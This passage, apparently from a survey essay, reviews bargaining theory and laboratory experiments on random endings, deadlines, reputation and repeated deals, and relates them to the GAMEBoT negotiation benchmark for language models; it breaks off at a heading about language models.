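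The survey also describes a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which every player starts out ordinary and can demand any share, but may then become stuck with that demand. In equilibrium, the players choose demands that add up to the surplus. If player 1 has a 10% chance of getting stuck and player 2 has a 1% chance, a common random ending would give them 20 and 10 points immediately. A standoff in which each demands 60% therefore depends on something that keeps the players from choosing compatible demands.

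An outside option can remove the standoff. In an argument by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which the survey summarises, players can leave for more than a stubborn opponent would give them. Suppose each player could get 13 points by leaving and 12 by giving in. A player who became convinced that the other was stubborn would leave, so pretending to be stubborn gains nothing, and the players immediately agree on the same division as in the model without stubborn types. By contrast, giving both players 3 points on failure raised the failure rate.

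A reputation for stubbornness can also hurt a player who bargains with two others at once. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who is stubborn in both negotiations or in neither, and everyone sees who gives in. Giving in to one opponent therefore reveals that the player would also give in to the other. The central player is never better off than in two separate negotiations and is sometimes worse off. This problem doesn't arise in GAMEBoT because each match is isolated and has only two players.

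### When nobody knows the deadline

When the risk is constant, the two players are as likely to settle at one moment of the standoff as at the next. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) studies what happens when the deadline is certain to come by some date but nobody knows exactly when. Jack Fanning was a doctoral student in 2011, when the US Congress came close to a default before raising the debt ceiling at the last moment. According to Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*, the episode led him to ask why so many negotiators run such risks.

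Ordinary players in the model imitate stubborn ones, as in Abreu and Gul's model. They give in at a rate proportional to the loss from waiting, which includes the risk that the deadline arrives in the next moment. This risk must grow without limit as the last possible date approaches, because the deadline must fall within the shrinking time that remains.

Suppose talks can last up to ten hours, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment of the tenth, both players ask for 60%, and stubborn players are rare. For patient players, the first nine hours are like GAMEBoT's safe rounds. One of them may give in outright, but otherwise nothing happens. In the tenth hour, the deadline arrives at a rate of 1 divided by the time left, and the two players together give in at four times that rate. Open talks therefore settle at a rate of 8 per hour with half an hour left and 40 per hour with six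 minutes left. Of the talks still open at the start of the tenth hour, half are over within eight minutes, and one in five eventually fails, as before.

As with private values, holding out is persuasive only when it is risky, so the result is brinkmanship, in which players settle late and sometimes miss the deadline. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) reports Fanning's finding that the settlement rate moves steadily in one direction when the possible deadlines lie close together. Deals cluster at the start, when the weaker player gives in, and near the deadline, with few in between.

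GAMEBoT's rule shares only part of this pattern. The risk of ending is constant from round 9, so deals begin abruptly in that round and become less common in each later one, and the chance that an open negotiation settles does not rise. GAMEBoT would produce a last-minute rush only if the chance of ending rose from round to round.

Fanning's *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (2016) shows that a publicly known deadline can produce the same behaviour if carrying out an agreement takes an unpredictable amount of time. Its example is the deadline for sports clubs to complete player transfers, when a deal struck before midnight can still fail because the paperwork is late. For patient players, this model is formally identical to the one with an uncertain deadline. The supplement also gives the concession rate for players with any failure payoff and any attitude to risk, which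 reduces to the formula above when the failure payoff is zero and the players are risk-neutral.

Fanning finds two different answers to how players divide the surplus when stubborn types become extremely rare. If stubborn players always make the same demand, the division approaches the Nash solution. The contest then lasts until shortly before the last possible date, when the danger of losing the deal is so much larger than the loss from delay that only the players' attitudes to risk and their failure payoffs affect the division. Two risk-neutral players who lose 1% and 2% per round would split the surplus evenly, while in Abreu and Gul's model they would get two-thirds and one-third.

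If stubborn players can instead follow demands that change over time, the division approaches the one that alternating offers would produce under the same uncertain deadline, and impatience matters again. A player who asks for more than this share loses more from delay than an opponent who imitates the alternating-offers demands, so the opponent establishes a reputation for stubbornness first. Patient, risk-neutral players with equal failure payoffs split evenly whether demands are fixed or change over time.

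### An experiment with stubborn opponents

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two bargainers chose their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed, and either bargainer could give in at any moment. In the main treatments, a participant faced either another participant or a computer that stuck to a set demand, and didn't know which. In a control treatment, the opponent was always another participant.

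Participants made the computer's demand more often when they might be facing the computer than in the control treatment. The theory predicts this, because a person can pass for a machine that never gives in only if their opponent might be facing one. But many participants still asked for an even split, and conflicts lasted longer than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found people who conceded to the computer's demand in their opening demands. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted such players in an evolutionary model, in which a population that contains players who insist on 60% must also contain some who ask for 40%.

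Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser take the longer conflicts as a sign that people behave as if stubborn opponents were fairly common. They cite similar evidence from eBay, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement and many end with no deal. If so, the results for very rare stubborn types, in which deals are prompt and moderate, may not describe well how people bargain. Alternatively, many participants may care about fairness and hold out for half without thinking about reputation.

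A later experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, described in the survey, gave participants outside options. Participants imitated the aggressive computer less, as Compte and Jehiel's argument implies, but they left the talks so often that the total gains from bargaining did not improve.

The experiment by Embrey and colleagues is mainly relevant to the risky rounds, because its model gives waiting a constant cost from the start, much as those rounds do. People may still react differently to a deal that shrinks than to one that might vanish. The experiment has no opening period in which waiting is free, so it can't show whether people hold out until the risk begins. The cost of waiting also doesn't rise over time, as it must to produce Fanning's late rush of deals. Other experiments with fixed deadlines do find such a rush, but they don't include opponents who are certain never to move.

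## What people do when talks may break down

In laboratory experiments, people usually agree on a split closer to even than the theory predicts. They also refuse offers they should accept under the theory, and some lose the deal as a result. Most of these experiments replaced the chance of ending with some other penalty for delay, so how far the results count against the theory of random endings depends on the experiment.

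### A chance of ending and a shrinking surplus

Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992) ran an experiment in which participants made alternating offers and a rejection could end the talks by chance. *Gaming with Fairness*, a later review by Rami Zwick and Vincent Mak, reports that the results were similar to those of an earlier experiment in which a rejection reduced the value of the surplus but never ended the talks.

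In *Two-person bargaining behavior in fixed discounting factors games with infinite horizon* (Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal, 1990), pairs bargained over 60 Israeli shekels with no last round. Each rejection reduced the money's value, at a rate that could differ between the two players. In a second experiment, the value fell faster. The predictions come from the formula for players who differ in patience.

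| Value left after a rejection, first proposer | Value left after a rejection, other player | Predicted share of first proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 91% |
| 67% | 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 91% |
| 17% | 17% | 86% |
| 17% | 50% | 55% |

The average final offers were in exactly the opposite order to the theory's prediction, so first proposers did worst where they should have done best. Participants didn't move towards the prediction as they gained experience. A model in which players aim for equal amounts of money fitted the data much better.

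Splitting the money equally can produce the reversed order when the first offer fails. Suppose the first proposer's money keeps 90% of its value in round 2 and the other player's keeps 50%. For both to end up with the same amount, the first proposer has to take 36% of the original surplus. If the rates are swapped, the first proposer takes 64%.

A random ending gives players no such reason to depart from an even split. If the talks survive, a deal is worth as much to both players as it was before, so equal money always means equal shares. But a random ending at p = 0.2 is a weak test of the theory, since the predicted split of 16.7 and 13.3 points is hard to tell apart from 15 each. The prediction differs clearly from an even split only when the risk is high. If a rejection ended talks five times in six, the first proposer's predicted share would be 86%.

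Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the rules and the numbers to see whether outcomes at least moved in the predicted direction. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth had done something similar in 1989. According to Zwick and Mak, both teams concluded that the theory failed to predict the size of the shares or the differences between treatments. Participants often rejected an offer and then made a counter-offer that would leave them with less than they had just refused. If talks have a 20% chance of ending, a player who refuses 10 points and then asks for 12 is also asking for less on average, because an 80% chance of 12 is worth 9.6.

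Both teams thought that people dislike being treated unfairly and that each side looks for the smallest offer the other will accept. Neither took the results to mean that bargainers try to be fair.

Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, found the same pattern when they repeated three of Ochs and Roth's treatments with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who bargained over the equivalent of about 80 and 40 euros. In theory, player 1 should have offered 16%, 40% or 60% of the surplus, depending on the number of rounds and how fast the money shrank for player 2. The average first offer was between 42% and 45% in all three treatments, and responders rejected between 12% and 23% of first offers.

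Heggedal and McKay then made the delays more real. In one version a rejection postponed payment by a week or a month, and in another it postponed the next round by a week. Average offers stayed between 43% and 50%, and rejections rose to between 28% and 36%. They chose not to use a random ending, partly because participants differ in how much they dislike risk, and partly because it is easy to make a surplus shrink at different rates for the two players.

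Kim and colleagues (2023) found more support for the theory. In their experiment, a rejection delayed payment, and talks had a random chance of ending but no fixed last round. Differences in patience affected bargaining broadly as Rubinstein's model predicts. In a game of this kind with a 25% chance of ending, about three-quarters of pairs agreed in round 1, and about nine in ten agreed before chance ended their talks. Many participants still proposed an even split, and the effects of patience were small.

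In *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time* (Leng, 2023), either player could make an offer at any moment, but then had to wait a set time before making another or accepting the opponent's. Waiting helps in theory, because a player who can't respond is committed to the offer, and the opponent has to accept it or let the surplus shrink. A longer waiting time or a lower rate of shrinkage raised a player's share of the money, as predicted. Having both advantages together had a weaker effect. Players in GAMEBoT have neither advantage, since they take turns and face the same draw.

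Theory also distinguishes a breakdown forced by chance, which gives players their failure payoffs, from one a player chooses in order to take an outside option. Binmore, Morgan and colleagues compared the two in the laboratory in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (1991). They concluded, according to Zwick and Mak, that people facing a new problem pick an equal division as an obvious compromise, then drop it once they understand where the advantages lie. Learning this takes repeated play and enough money at stake for people to study the rules. Participants who had switched to using their advantage were willing to call the result fair.

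### Deals just before a deadline

When bargainers know the deadline, they often reach agreement just before it instead, a pattern called the deadline effect. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found a similar concentration of late agreements in the laboratory. Gneezy and colleagues note that this pattern seems to hold across different bargaining conditions far more consistently than any particular division does.

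Gneezy and colleagues designed the reverse ultimatum game so that a deadline should matter a great deal. The proposer offers the responder some of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either raise the offer by at least one token or walk away, which leaves both with nothing. The proposer must always keep at least one token.

Without a deadline, a self-interested proposer would rather raise the offer than end up with zero, so the responder can refuse until the offer reaches 24. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to hold out for more. So in theory a deadline moves 23 of the 25 tokens from the responder to the proposer.

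In all, 96 participants played 25 games each, with a new random partner every time. The failure rates in the table come from comparing the number of agreements with the number of games.

| | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Average in the last five games | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 20% |
| One minute | 1 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 22% |

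The deadline moved offers in the predicted direction, but by two or three tokens instead of the predicted 23. Agreements came near the deadline. More games ended without agreement when there was a deadline, which the theory does not allow for when players are patient and perfectly informed.

The games without a deadline could also end unpredictably, because a responder couldn't be sure the proposer would come back after a refusal. Proposers never walked away when responders refused fewer than 12 tokens, but they did after 4 of 166 refusals of 12 and 25 of 128 refusals of 13. A responder who refused 12 in the hope of 13 could therefore expect 12.7, so refusing made sense, while one who refused 13 in the hope of 14 could expect only 11.3.

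The 20% risk of breakdown after an offer of 13 is refused happens to match GAMEBoT's, but in GAMEBoT the risk does not depend on the offer. Human proposers seem to give up because a generous offer was refused.

Shorter deadlines can also make agreement less likely. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied how long pairs had to agree in an unstructured negotiation, where players could make offers whenever they liked. First proposals and concessions were much the same under every deadline. But with less time, pairs settled on the even split less often and more often failed to agree, especially if their first proposals had been far apart. Those that did agree were more likely to do so at the last moment.

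### Known and uncertain deadlines compared

Olivier Bochet, Manshu Khanna and Simon Siegenthaler compared known and uncertain deadlines in the same experiment. They tested the theory that an uncertain deadline should reduce bargaining failures because neither side can plan a last-second ultimatum. Their abstract appears in the programme for *Who Gets What and Why* (2026), an Economic Science Association conference session on bargaining experiments.

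Talks failed more often when the deadline was slightly uncertain than when it was fixed or very uncertain. The pattern was the same whether or not the players knew each other's values.

This contradicts Yildiz's argument in *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* that making the deadline only slightly uncertain is enough to bring immediate agreement between the over-optimistic players described earlier. In the experiment, slight uncertainty was the worst of the three.

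Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025) have registered a further experiment in *Bargaining and Deadlines*. The deadline will come either after exactly 90 seconds or at a random moment in the 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds after that, with every moment equally likely. They plan to have 384 participants play 20 negotiations each, and for some of them the payoff will also shrink over time. In an earlier version of the task, about a quarter of the negotiations in which both sides could have gained ended without a deal.

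This kind of design is probably the closest that laboratory experiments have come to GAMEBoT's rule. Talks cannot break down in the first 90 seconds, but they can after that. However, as in Fanning's model of uncertain deadlines, the risk rises towards a last possible moment instead of staying constant.

One plausible reason for the failures is that people with a two-second window still wait for the final second but can no longer tell when it is. A longer window gives them time to see that the talks are at risk and to settle. If GAMEBoT's players never agree, they get an average of five risky rounds after eight safe ones. Relative to the safe phase, that is a much longer risky phase than 16 seconds after 90. If the pattern carries over, GAMEBoT's rule should belong with the uncertain deadlines that did comparatively well.

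Bochet and colleagues also tried messages that promoted equal sharing or stressed the danger of delay. Neither reduced failures, but letting players offer a range of acceptable prices did. Lin and colleagues' advice that models consider being more cooperative after round 8 is much like the messages that didn't reduce failures among people.

No experiment on single negotiations seems to have used safe rounds followed by a constant chance of ending. The closest evidence comes from negotiations with deadlines, and it suggests that many people would hold out until the risk begins.

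### Why people stay close to half

The ultimatum game provides good evidence that fairness is the explanation. Responders often refuse positive offers of less than half, although refusing leaves them with nothing, and proposers usually offer much more than the theory says they need to. Proposers in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment behaved like these responders. A proposer whose offer of 13 of 25 tokens was refused could have offered 14 and kept 11, but in about a fifth of cases the proposer walked away with nothing.

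However, a dislike of unequal outcomes explains only part of what people do. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) had participants bargain over three rounds for a surplus that started at $5 and halved after each rejection. In theory the first offer should be about $1.25, but the average was $2.11. When participants knew that their opponent was a computer, which could not resent a small share, the average offer was only a little lower.

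The participants had to call up information about the later rounds on a screen, so the experimenters could see what they looked at. Most looked a little way ahead and did not work backward from the last round, though they could quickly learn to. When trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the theoretical figure and $2.11. Offers may have stayed above the theoretical figure because a trained player who expects an untrained one to refuse a small offer has a good reason to offer more.

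Failing to look ahead would have a different effect under a random ending, where there is no last round to reason from. Suppose players look only one round ahead and expect it to end in an even split. In a safe round, the responder expects 15 points from refusing and so won't accept less. In a risky round, refusing is worth 80% of 15, or 12, so the responder accepts 12 and the proposer keeps 18, more than the 16.7 the proposer would get if both players reasoned fully. Short-sighted players should therefore split less evenly in the risky rounds, and if people still split evenly there, short-sightedness is not the reason.

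Risk aversion is no help either, because the theory gives the first proposer a larger share when both players are equally risk-averse.

The evidence is mixed on whether inexperience explains why people depart from the prediction. Heggedal and McKay found no trend over ten games. Offers in Gneezy and colleagues' games hardly changed over 25, and the small changes were mostly towards an even split and away from the prediction. A later experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), which Zwick and Mak describe, supports the explanation. Participants first played against robots programmed to settle on a particular division, such as equal shares. When they then played one another, they began with the division they had learned from the robots and gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game.

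Experience may also teach people a convention instead of the equilibrium. In *Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations*, an experiment on sequential bargaining, players began with different ideas of what the other would accept and came to share one over time. Refusing small offers helped sustain the convention, even though the threat to refuse them is not credible in theory. The effect of experience then depends on who learns faster. If proposers learn that small offers get refused before responders learn that refusing them is futile, offers move towards half and stay there.

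Another possibility is that participants don't believe the stated chance of ending, or don't understand what it implies. This could affect when they agree, since a player who thinks talks will never end loses nothing by waiting, but it does little to explain the even splits. In the running example, a player who takes the 20% chance for 10% should expect the first proposer to get 15.8 points, and one who takes it for 40% should expect 18.8. At higher risks, only a very large mistake could explain a nearly even split. If rejections ended talks five times in six, participants would have to treat that chance as about 18% for the theory to give the first proposer only 55%.

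Participants might also suspect, often correctly, that the experimenter will stop an "endless" game at some point. In one Weg and Zwick experiment, the game with no announced end stopped after round 14. But in a game with a 20% risk of breakdown from the start, a hidden limit of 14 rounds lowers the first proposer's share by less than one point out of 30, even if both players guess the limit exactly.

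The even splits therefore seem to come mainly from fairness, or from a convention of equal sharing that looks like fairness. Limited foresight seems to help the convention survive. Many opponents in the stubborn-types experiment described earlier also asked for half, which fits this explanation.

### Where the theory works

The theory predicts behavior much better when each rejection costs each player a fixed sum. Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990) had pairs divide 30 shekels with no limit on the number of rounds. In one treatment, each rejection cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5.

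A small difference of this kind should give the player with the lower cost everything. Suppose player 1 has the lower cost and expects x shekels as proposer in some round. In the round before, player 2 has to offer x − 0.1 and keeps 30.1 − x. One round earlier, player 1 needs to offer player 2 only 27.6 − x, which is 2.5 less than player 2 would get by refusing, and keeps x + 2.4. Player 1's share grows by 2.4 shekels for every two rounds further back, until nothing is left for player 2. If player 2 makes the first offer, player 2 keeps only 0.1.

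Zwick and Mak report strong support for this prediction. Low-cost players often demanded nearly the whole surplus, and their opponents often offered it to them. With experience, low-cost players generally got the share the theory predicted. Rapoport and colleagues thought their own results gave the theory limited support. Even so, the contrast with games with a shrinking surplus is striking, because the fixed-cost prediction is far more lopsided than most of the predictions people ignored in those games.

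In Weg and Zwick (1994), pairs bargained over $20 with costs of $2.00 and $0.10 per round. In some games either player could quit, which left both with only the costs they had already run up. A self-interested player would never quit, so the theory predicts the same division with or without the option.

| Games in which the low-cost player made the first offer, third time in the role | No quitting | Quitting allowed |
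|---|---|---|
| Opening demand that a quarter of first proposers matched or exceeded | $18 | $14 |
| Games that gave the low-cost player at least 80% of the surplus | 59% | 0% |

High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games. The possibility alone was enough to hold down the other side's demands.

Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to whether the weaker player can remove the inequality. If the surplus shrinks, repeated refusals bring both payoffs towards zero, where they are equal, and quitting has nearly the same effect. With fixed costs and no way to quit, holding out for equality puts the weaker player further behind with each refusal.

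They add that people treat advantages differently depending on their source. A player's own patience, costs or alternatives seem a legitimate source of power, like height in basketball. An advantage that comes from the rules, such as making the first or last offer, seems more like a sloping court, and people are slower to notice it and more inclined to resist it.

How much people resist unequal offers also depends on what rejection costs each side. Zwick and Chen (1999) had pairs divide 50 Hong Kong dollars, with each rejection costing one player between 0.5 and 5 dollars and the other between 10 and 14.5. In theory, the low-cost player should get at least 90% whatever the exact costs. But high-cost players sometimes rejected an offer and then asked for less than it would have given them. They did this more often when rejection cost them less and the other player more, and less often as they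 gained experience. The low-cost players' opening demands did not fall, so the high-cost players had evidently learned to accept unequal shares.

A random ending resembles the shrinking surplus in each of these ways. Either player can bring about equality by refusing until talks end, and the first proposer's advantage comes from the rules. The player with the smaller share also loses less when an offer is refused. Suppose player 1 demands 25 points in a risky round and offers 5, and the same deal would be available in the next round. If player 2 refuses, player 2 loses one point on average and player 1 loses five. In the safe rounds, neither player loses anything from a refusal. On Zwick and Mak's account, people under GAMEBoT's rule should therefore refuse lopsided offers readily and settle near 15 points each.

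The predicted split changes if one player has something to fall back on. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that player 1 would get 6 points if talks fail and player 2 would get none. This raises the share player 1 should get. The advantage doesn't depend on the order of play, and player 2 can't remove it by refusing, because player 1 would still get the 6 points in a breakdown. People would probably concede more of this advantage than of the one held by whoever happens to make the first risky offer.

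## Random endings when the same players bargain again and again

A random ending can cut off a single negotiation before the players reach a deal, as in GAMEBoT. It can also end a relationship made of many deals, as when a buyer and a supplier sign a new contract every month without knowing which will be their last. A higher chance of ending pushes players to concede in the first case, but in the second it makes the other player's goodwill less valuable, so each player has more reason to take as much as they can now.

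### When honesty pays

A player in a single negotiation often gains by hiding their values, even when both players would do better if both were honest. Suppose that in every deal two honest players earn 20 points each. If only one player deceives the other, that player gets 26 and the other gets 8. If both deceive, each gets 14.

A player earns 6 more points by deceiving, whatever the other player does. This makes the deal a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. If the players meet only once, both deceive.

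Now suppose that another deal follows each one with probability q, and that the players find out after each deal whether the other was honest. Both are honest until someone deceives, and after that both deceive forever. A player who deceives gains 6 points now and then earns 14 instead of 20 in every later deal. Honesty therefore pays if the players can expect at least one more deal on average. The expected number of later deals is

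q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

which is at least 1 when q is at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from deceiving an honest partner divided by the difference between deceiving an honest partner and mutual deception, here (26 − 20)/(26 − 14).

The table shows how the same chance of ending affects a single deal, where the draw follows a rejected offer, and a relationship, where it follows a completed deal.

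| Chance of ending | Single deal: improvement needed to justify refusing an offer | Relationship: expected later deals | Average later loss from deceiving now | Can honesty last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 9 | 54 points | Yes |
| 0.2 | 25% | 4 | 24 points | Yes |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 6 points | Just |
| 0.6 | 150% | 0.67 | 4 points | No |

The 0.5 threshold assumes the harshest punishment. q must be at least 0.54 if the players return to honesty after three deals of mutual deception, and at least 0.62 if they return after two. The threshold also assumes that the partner always discovers deception. If the partner discovers only half of all deceptions, q must be at least two-thirds. Partial discovery is probably closer to real bargaining, where a player may never learn what a deal was worth to the other.

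Even when q is high enough, players may still deceive each other. Two players who always deceive are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only honest one. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, describe a stricter test, which earlier studies found to be related to how often people cooperate. The test is whether starting honestly is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to be honest until deceived or to deceive every time. In the example, it is better only if q is at least two-thirds.

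### A known last deal, and safe deals before the risk

If the players know which deal is the last, backward induction leads them to deceive in every deal. If the tenth is the last, both deceive in it because no later deal is at stake. Being honest in the ninth then can't make the tenth honest, so they deceive there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Each earns 140 points instead of the 200 they would earn by being honest. A random ending prevents this as long as q is high enough. According to Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), more than half a century of experiments has not settled whether people learn backward induction with experience.

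GAMEBoT's rule can be applied to a relationship by guaranteeing that another deal follows each of the first eight and giving each later deal a 20% chance of being the last. A player who deceives in the first deal then loses 6 points in each of an average of 12 later deals, or 72 points. The average loss is 30 points for deceiving in the eighth deal and 24 for deceiving in the ninth or any later one. The immediate gain from deceiving is 6 points in every deal, so honesty is hardest to sustain from the ninth deal on. If honesty is worthwhile there, it is also worthwhile in the first eight deals.

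If q were 0.4, both players would deceive from the ninth deal on. Honesty in the eighth deal would then protect no later honesty, as in the ninth of ten fixed deals, so the players would deceive there too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier deal. So in theory, safe deals strengthen a relationship in which honesty would last through the risky phase anyway, but no number of them can keep the players honest if it wouldn't.

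Fréchette and Yuksel mention an experiment by Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted on collusion between two competing firms that had guaranteed rounds followed by a random ending. Participants colluded more in the guaranteed rounds, as expected if people respond to how much of the future is secure.

### What people do when a relationship may end

Most experiments on random endings in repeated games use the prisoner's dilemma, not bargaining. In these experiments, a round is one complete play of the game, so it corresponds to a whole deal in the example above, not to an offer and its answer.

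Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas against a series of partners. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. After some practice, participants cooperated 9% of the time when the game always ended after one round, 27% when it continued with probability 0.5, and about 37% when it continued with probability 0.75.

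People might cooperate more just because a game is longer, whether or not they know when it will end. Dal Bó therefore ran other sessions with games of exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths under the random rule. The table shows how often participants cooperated in the first four rounds when the average length was four.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability 0.75 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
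| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the known last round, participants cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. They also cooperated less from the start, so evidently many of them looked ahead to the end.

Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, for which the formula above gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. When the continuation probability was 0.5, between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the higher threshold and in 19% with the lower one. This is good evidence that people respond to the threshold itself, since the payoffs differed only slightly. But 19% is still low, and even at a continuation probability of 0.75, well above both thresholds, both players defected in about half of all rounds.

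In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games. With experience, cooperation fell to low levels in games where it could not be an equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but even experienced participants often failed to achieve it in games where it could be.

Fréchette and Yuksel kept the weight on future payoffs fixed at 0.75 and varied how the game ended. The threshold was 0.29 with their first set of payoffs and 0.86 with their second. Under the usual random ending, participants cooperated in the first round 75% of the time with the first set and 20% with the second.

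Another version began with four guaranteed rounds, in which payoffs shrank by a quarter from each round to the next. After that, payoffs stopped shrinking and each further round followed with probability 0.75. In theory this gives the same incentives as a random ending from the start, but participants cooperated less in the first round (53% of the time with the first set of payoffs) and more of them defected throughout. Cooperation did not visibly change when the random phase began, which makes sense because the shrinking payoffs had already made the future matter less. Payoffs don't shrink in GAMEBoT's safe rounds, so the start of the random phase should be more noticeable there.

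Under the usual random ending, participants were also more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous game had run long, although its length carried no information about the next game. If players remember earlier games, a tester who runs only a few under a random rule could therefore get different results by chance.

### Guaranteed rounds followed by a constant risk

*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) comes closest to GAMEBoT's timing. Ten pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma under each of four endings, all with at least 22 rounds. Under the two random endings, the game continued after round 22 with probability 1/6 or 5/6. The cooperation rates cover the first 22 rounds.

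| Ending | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Known to be after round 22 | 42% |
| Unknown, at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| At least 22 rounds, then continues with probability 1/6 | 60% |
| At least 22 rounds, then continues with probability 5/6 | 61% |

The threshold for these payoffs is 4/13, or 0.31. A continuation probability of 1/6 is well below it, so in theory players should defect in round 22 and, by the unravelling argument, in every earlier round. Yet participants cooperated as much as they did at 5/6. Cooperation also did not differ significantly between the known and the random endings, though with ten pairs per ending, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. Cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds when participants knew the end, and there was no comparable drop under the other endings.

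This seems to conflict with Dal Bó's results, and *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* describes the evidence on random endings as mixed. One likely reason is that Normann and Wallace's pairs played one long game, while Dal Bó's participants played many short ones and learned during the session to defect when the end was fixed. In a later version of their study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011) similarly suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction affects what they do. They also find that people cooperate more in games with a longer expected length.

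The risk of the game ending was also far away. A participant in round 5 had 17 guaranteed rounds ahead, so whether the game would continue after round 22 may have seemed unimportant. Both explanations suggest that inexperienced players would mostly respond to the block of guaranteed deals and pay little attention to the chance of continuing after it.

Distrust does not explain every failure to follow the theory. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that their opponent was a computer that would cooperate until they first defected and would defect from then on. With the payoffs used, cooperating throughout is best if the continuation probability is above 0.5, and defecting throughout is best if it is below. Students responded strongly to the probability, cooperating in the first round 10% of the time when it was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. But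 only 2% of them made the best choice in every round of every game, and about half cooperated at least once after defecting, when the computer would defect whatever they did.

A substantial minority of players tried to guess the last round and defect in it. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience. It is a mistake when the chance of ending is constant, because the expected number of further rounds is always the same. If people make the same mistake in a series of deals, they would become less honest as the relationship goes on, even though their reason to be honest has not changed.

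### Bargaining over one new surplus after another

*Repeated bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2017) models the offers that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out when it reduces each deal to a choice between two actions. A new surplus of random size arrives in every period, and a coin toss decides who proposes how to divide it. If the responder accepts, the players move on to the next surplus. If the responder refuses, they alternate offers over the disputed surplus and lose every new surplus that arrives during the dispute.

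The model uses time discounting. A random ending gives the same result if, after every period, the whole relationship ends with probability 1 − q, including any dispute in progress. Replacing the discount factor with q, the proposer takes the entire surplus if it is no more than half the average size. If it is larger, the proposer keeps

(m + q × a/2)/(1 + q)

where m is the size of the current surplus and a is the average size. The responder accepts at once in every case.

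| Size of the current surplus (average 30, q = 0.8) | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |

With a single surplus of 30, the proposer would get only 16.7. The prospect of later deals strengthens the proposer because a refusal now also delays the next deal and destroys its surplus, half of which the responder expected to get. When the current surplus is small, refusing is never worth that loss. The advantage remains when q is close to 1, where a proposer with an average surplus of 30 would still keep 22.5 points. Neither player is favoured in the long run, since each proposes half the time.

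Repetition therefore has a different effect here than it does on honesty. Both players can see the size of the surplus, so neither has anything to lie about. The theorem covers only strategies that ignore the past, which rules out rewarding a generous partner or punishing a greedy one. Rachmilevitch suspects that no other equilibria exist but has no proof.

The same pressure arises if a breakdown in one deal ends the whole relationship. Suppose the players will divide a fixed number of surpluses of 30 points, one after another, with a coin toss deciding who proposes first each time. Refusing an offer carries a 20% chance of ending everything, while accepting one carries no risk. Let V be what each player expects from the later deals, or 15 points per deal. A responder who is offered 30 − x is indifferent when

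30 − x + V = 0.8(x + V), so x = (30 + 0.2V)/1.8

| Later deals at stake | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's points in the current deal | 16.7 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 30 |

With eight later deals at stake, the responder would accept an offer of zero points in the current one, because refusing would risk 120 points to gain at most 30.

This variant separates the two effects of a random ending. The risk that a refusal ends the relationship pushes the players to settle, but because they settle at once, the relationship is never cut short and they can still count on the later deals that make honesty worthwhile. A designer who wants both quick agreements and honest dealing should therefore attach the risk to refused offers, not completed deals. The drawback is that whoever proposes first gets a large advantage. When values are private, some offers will also be refused in equilibrium,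 and a single refusal could end a valuable relationship.

### Language models with 200 guaranteed rounds

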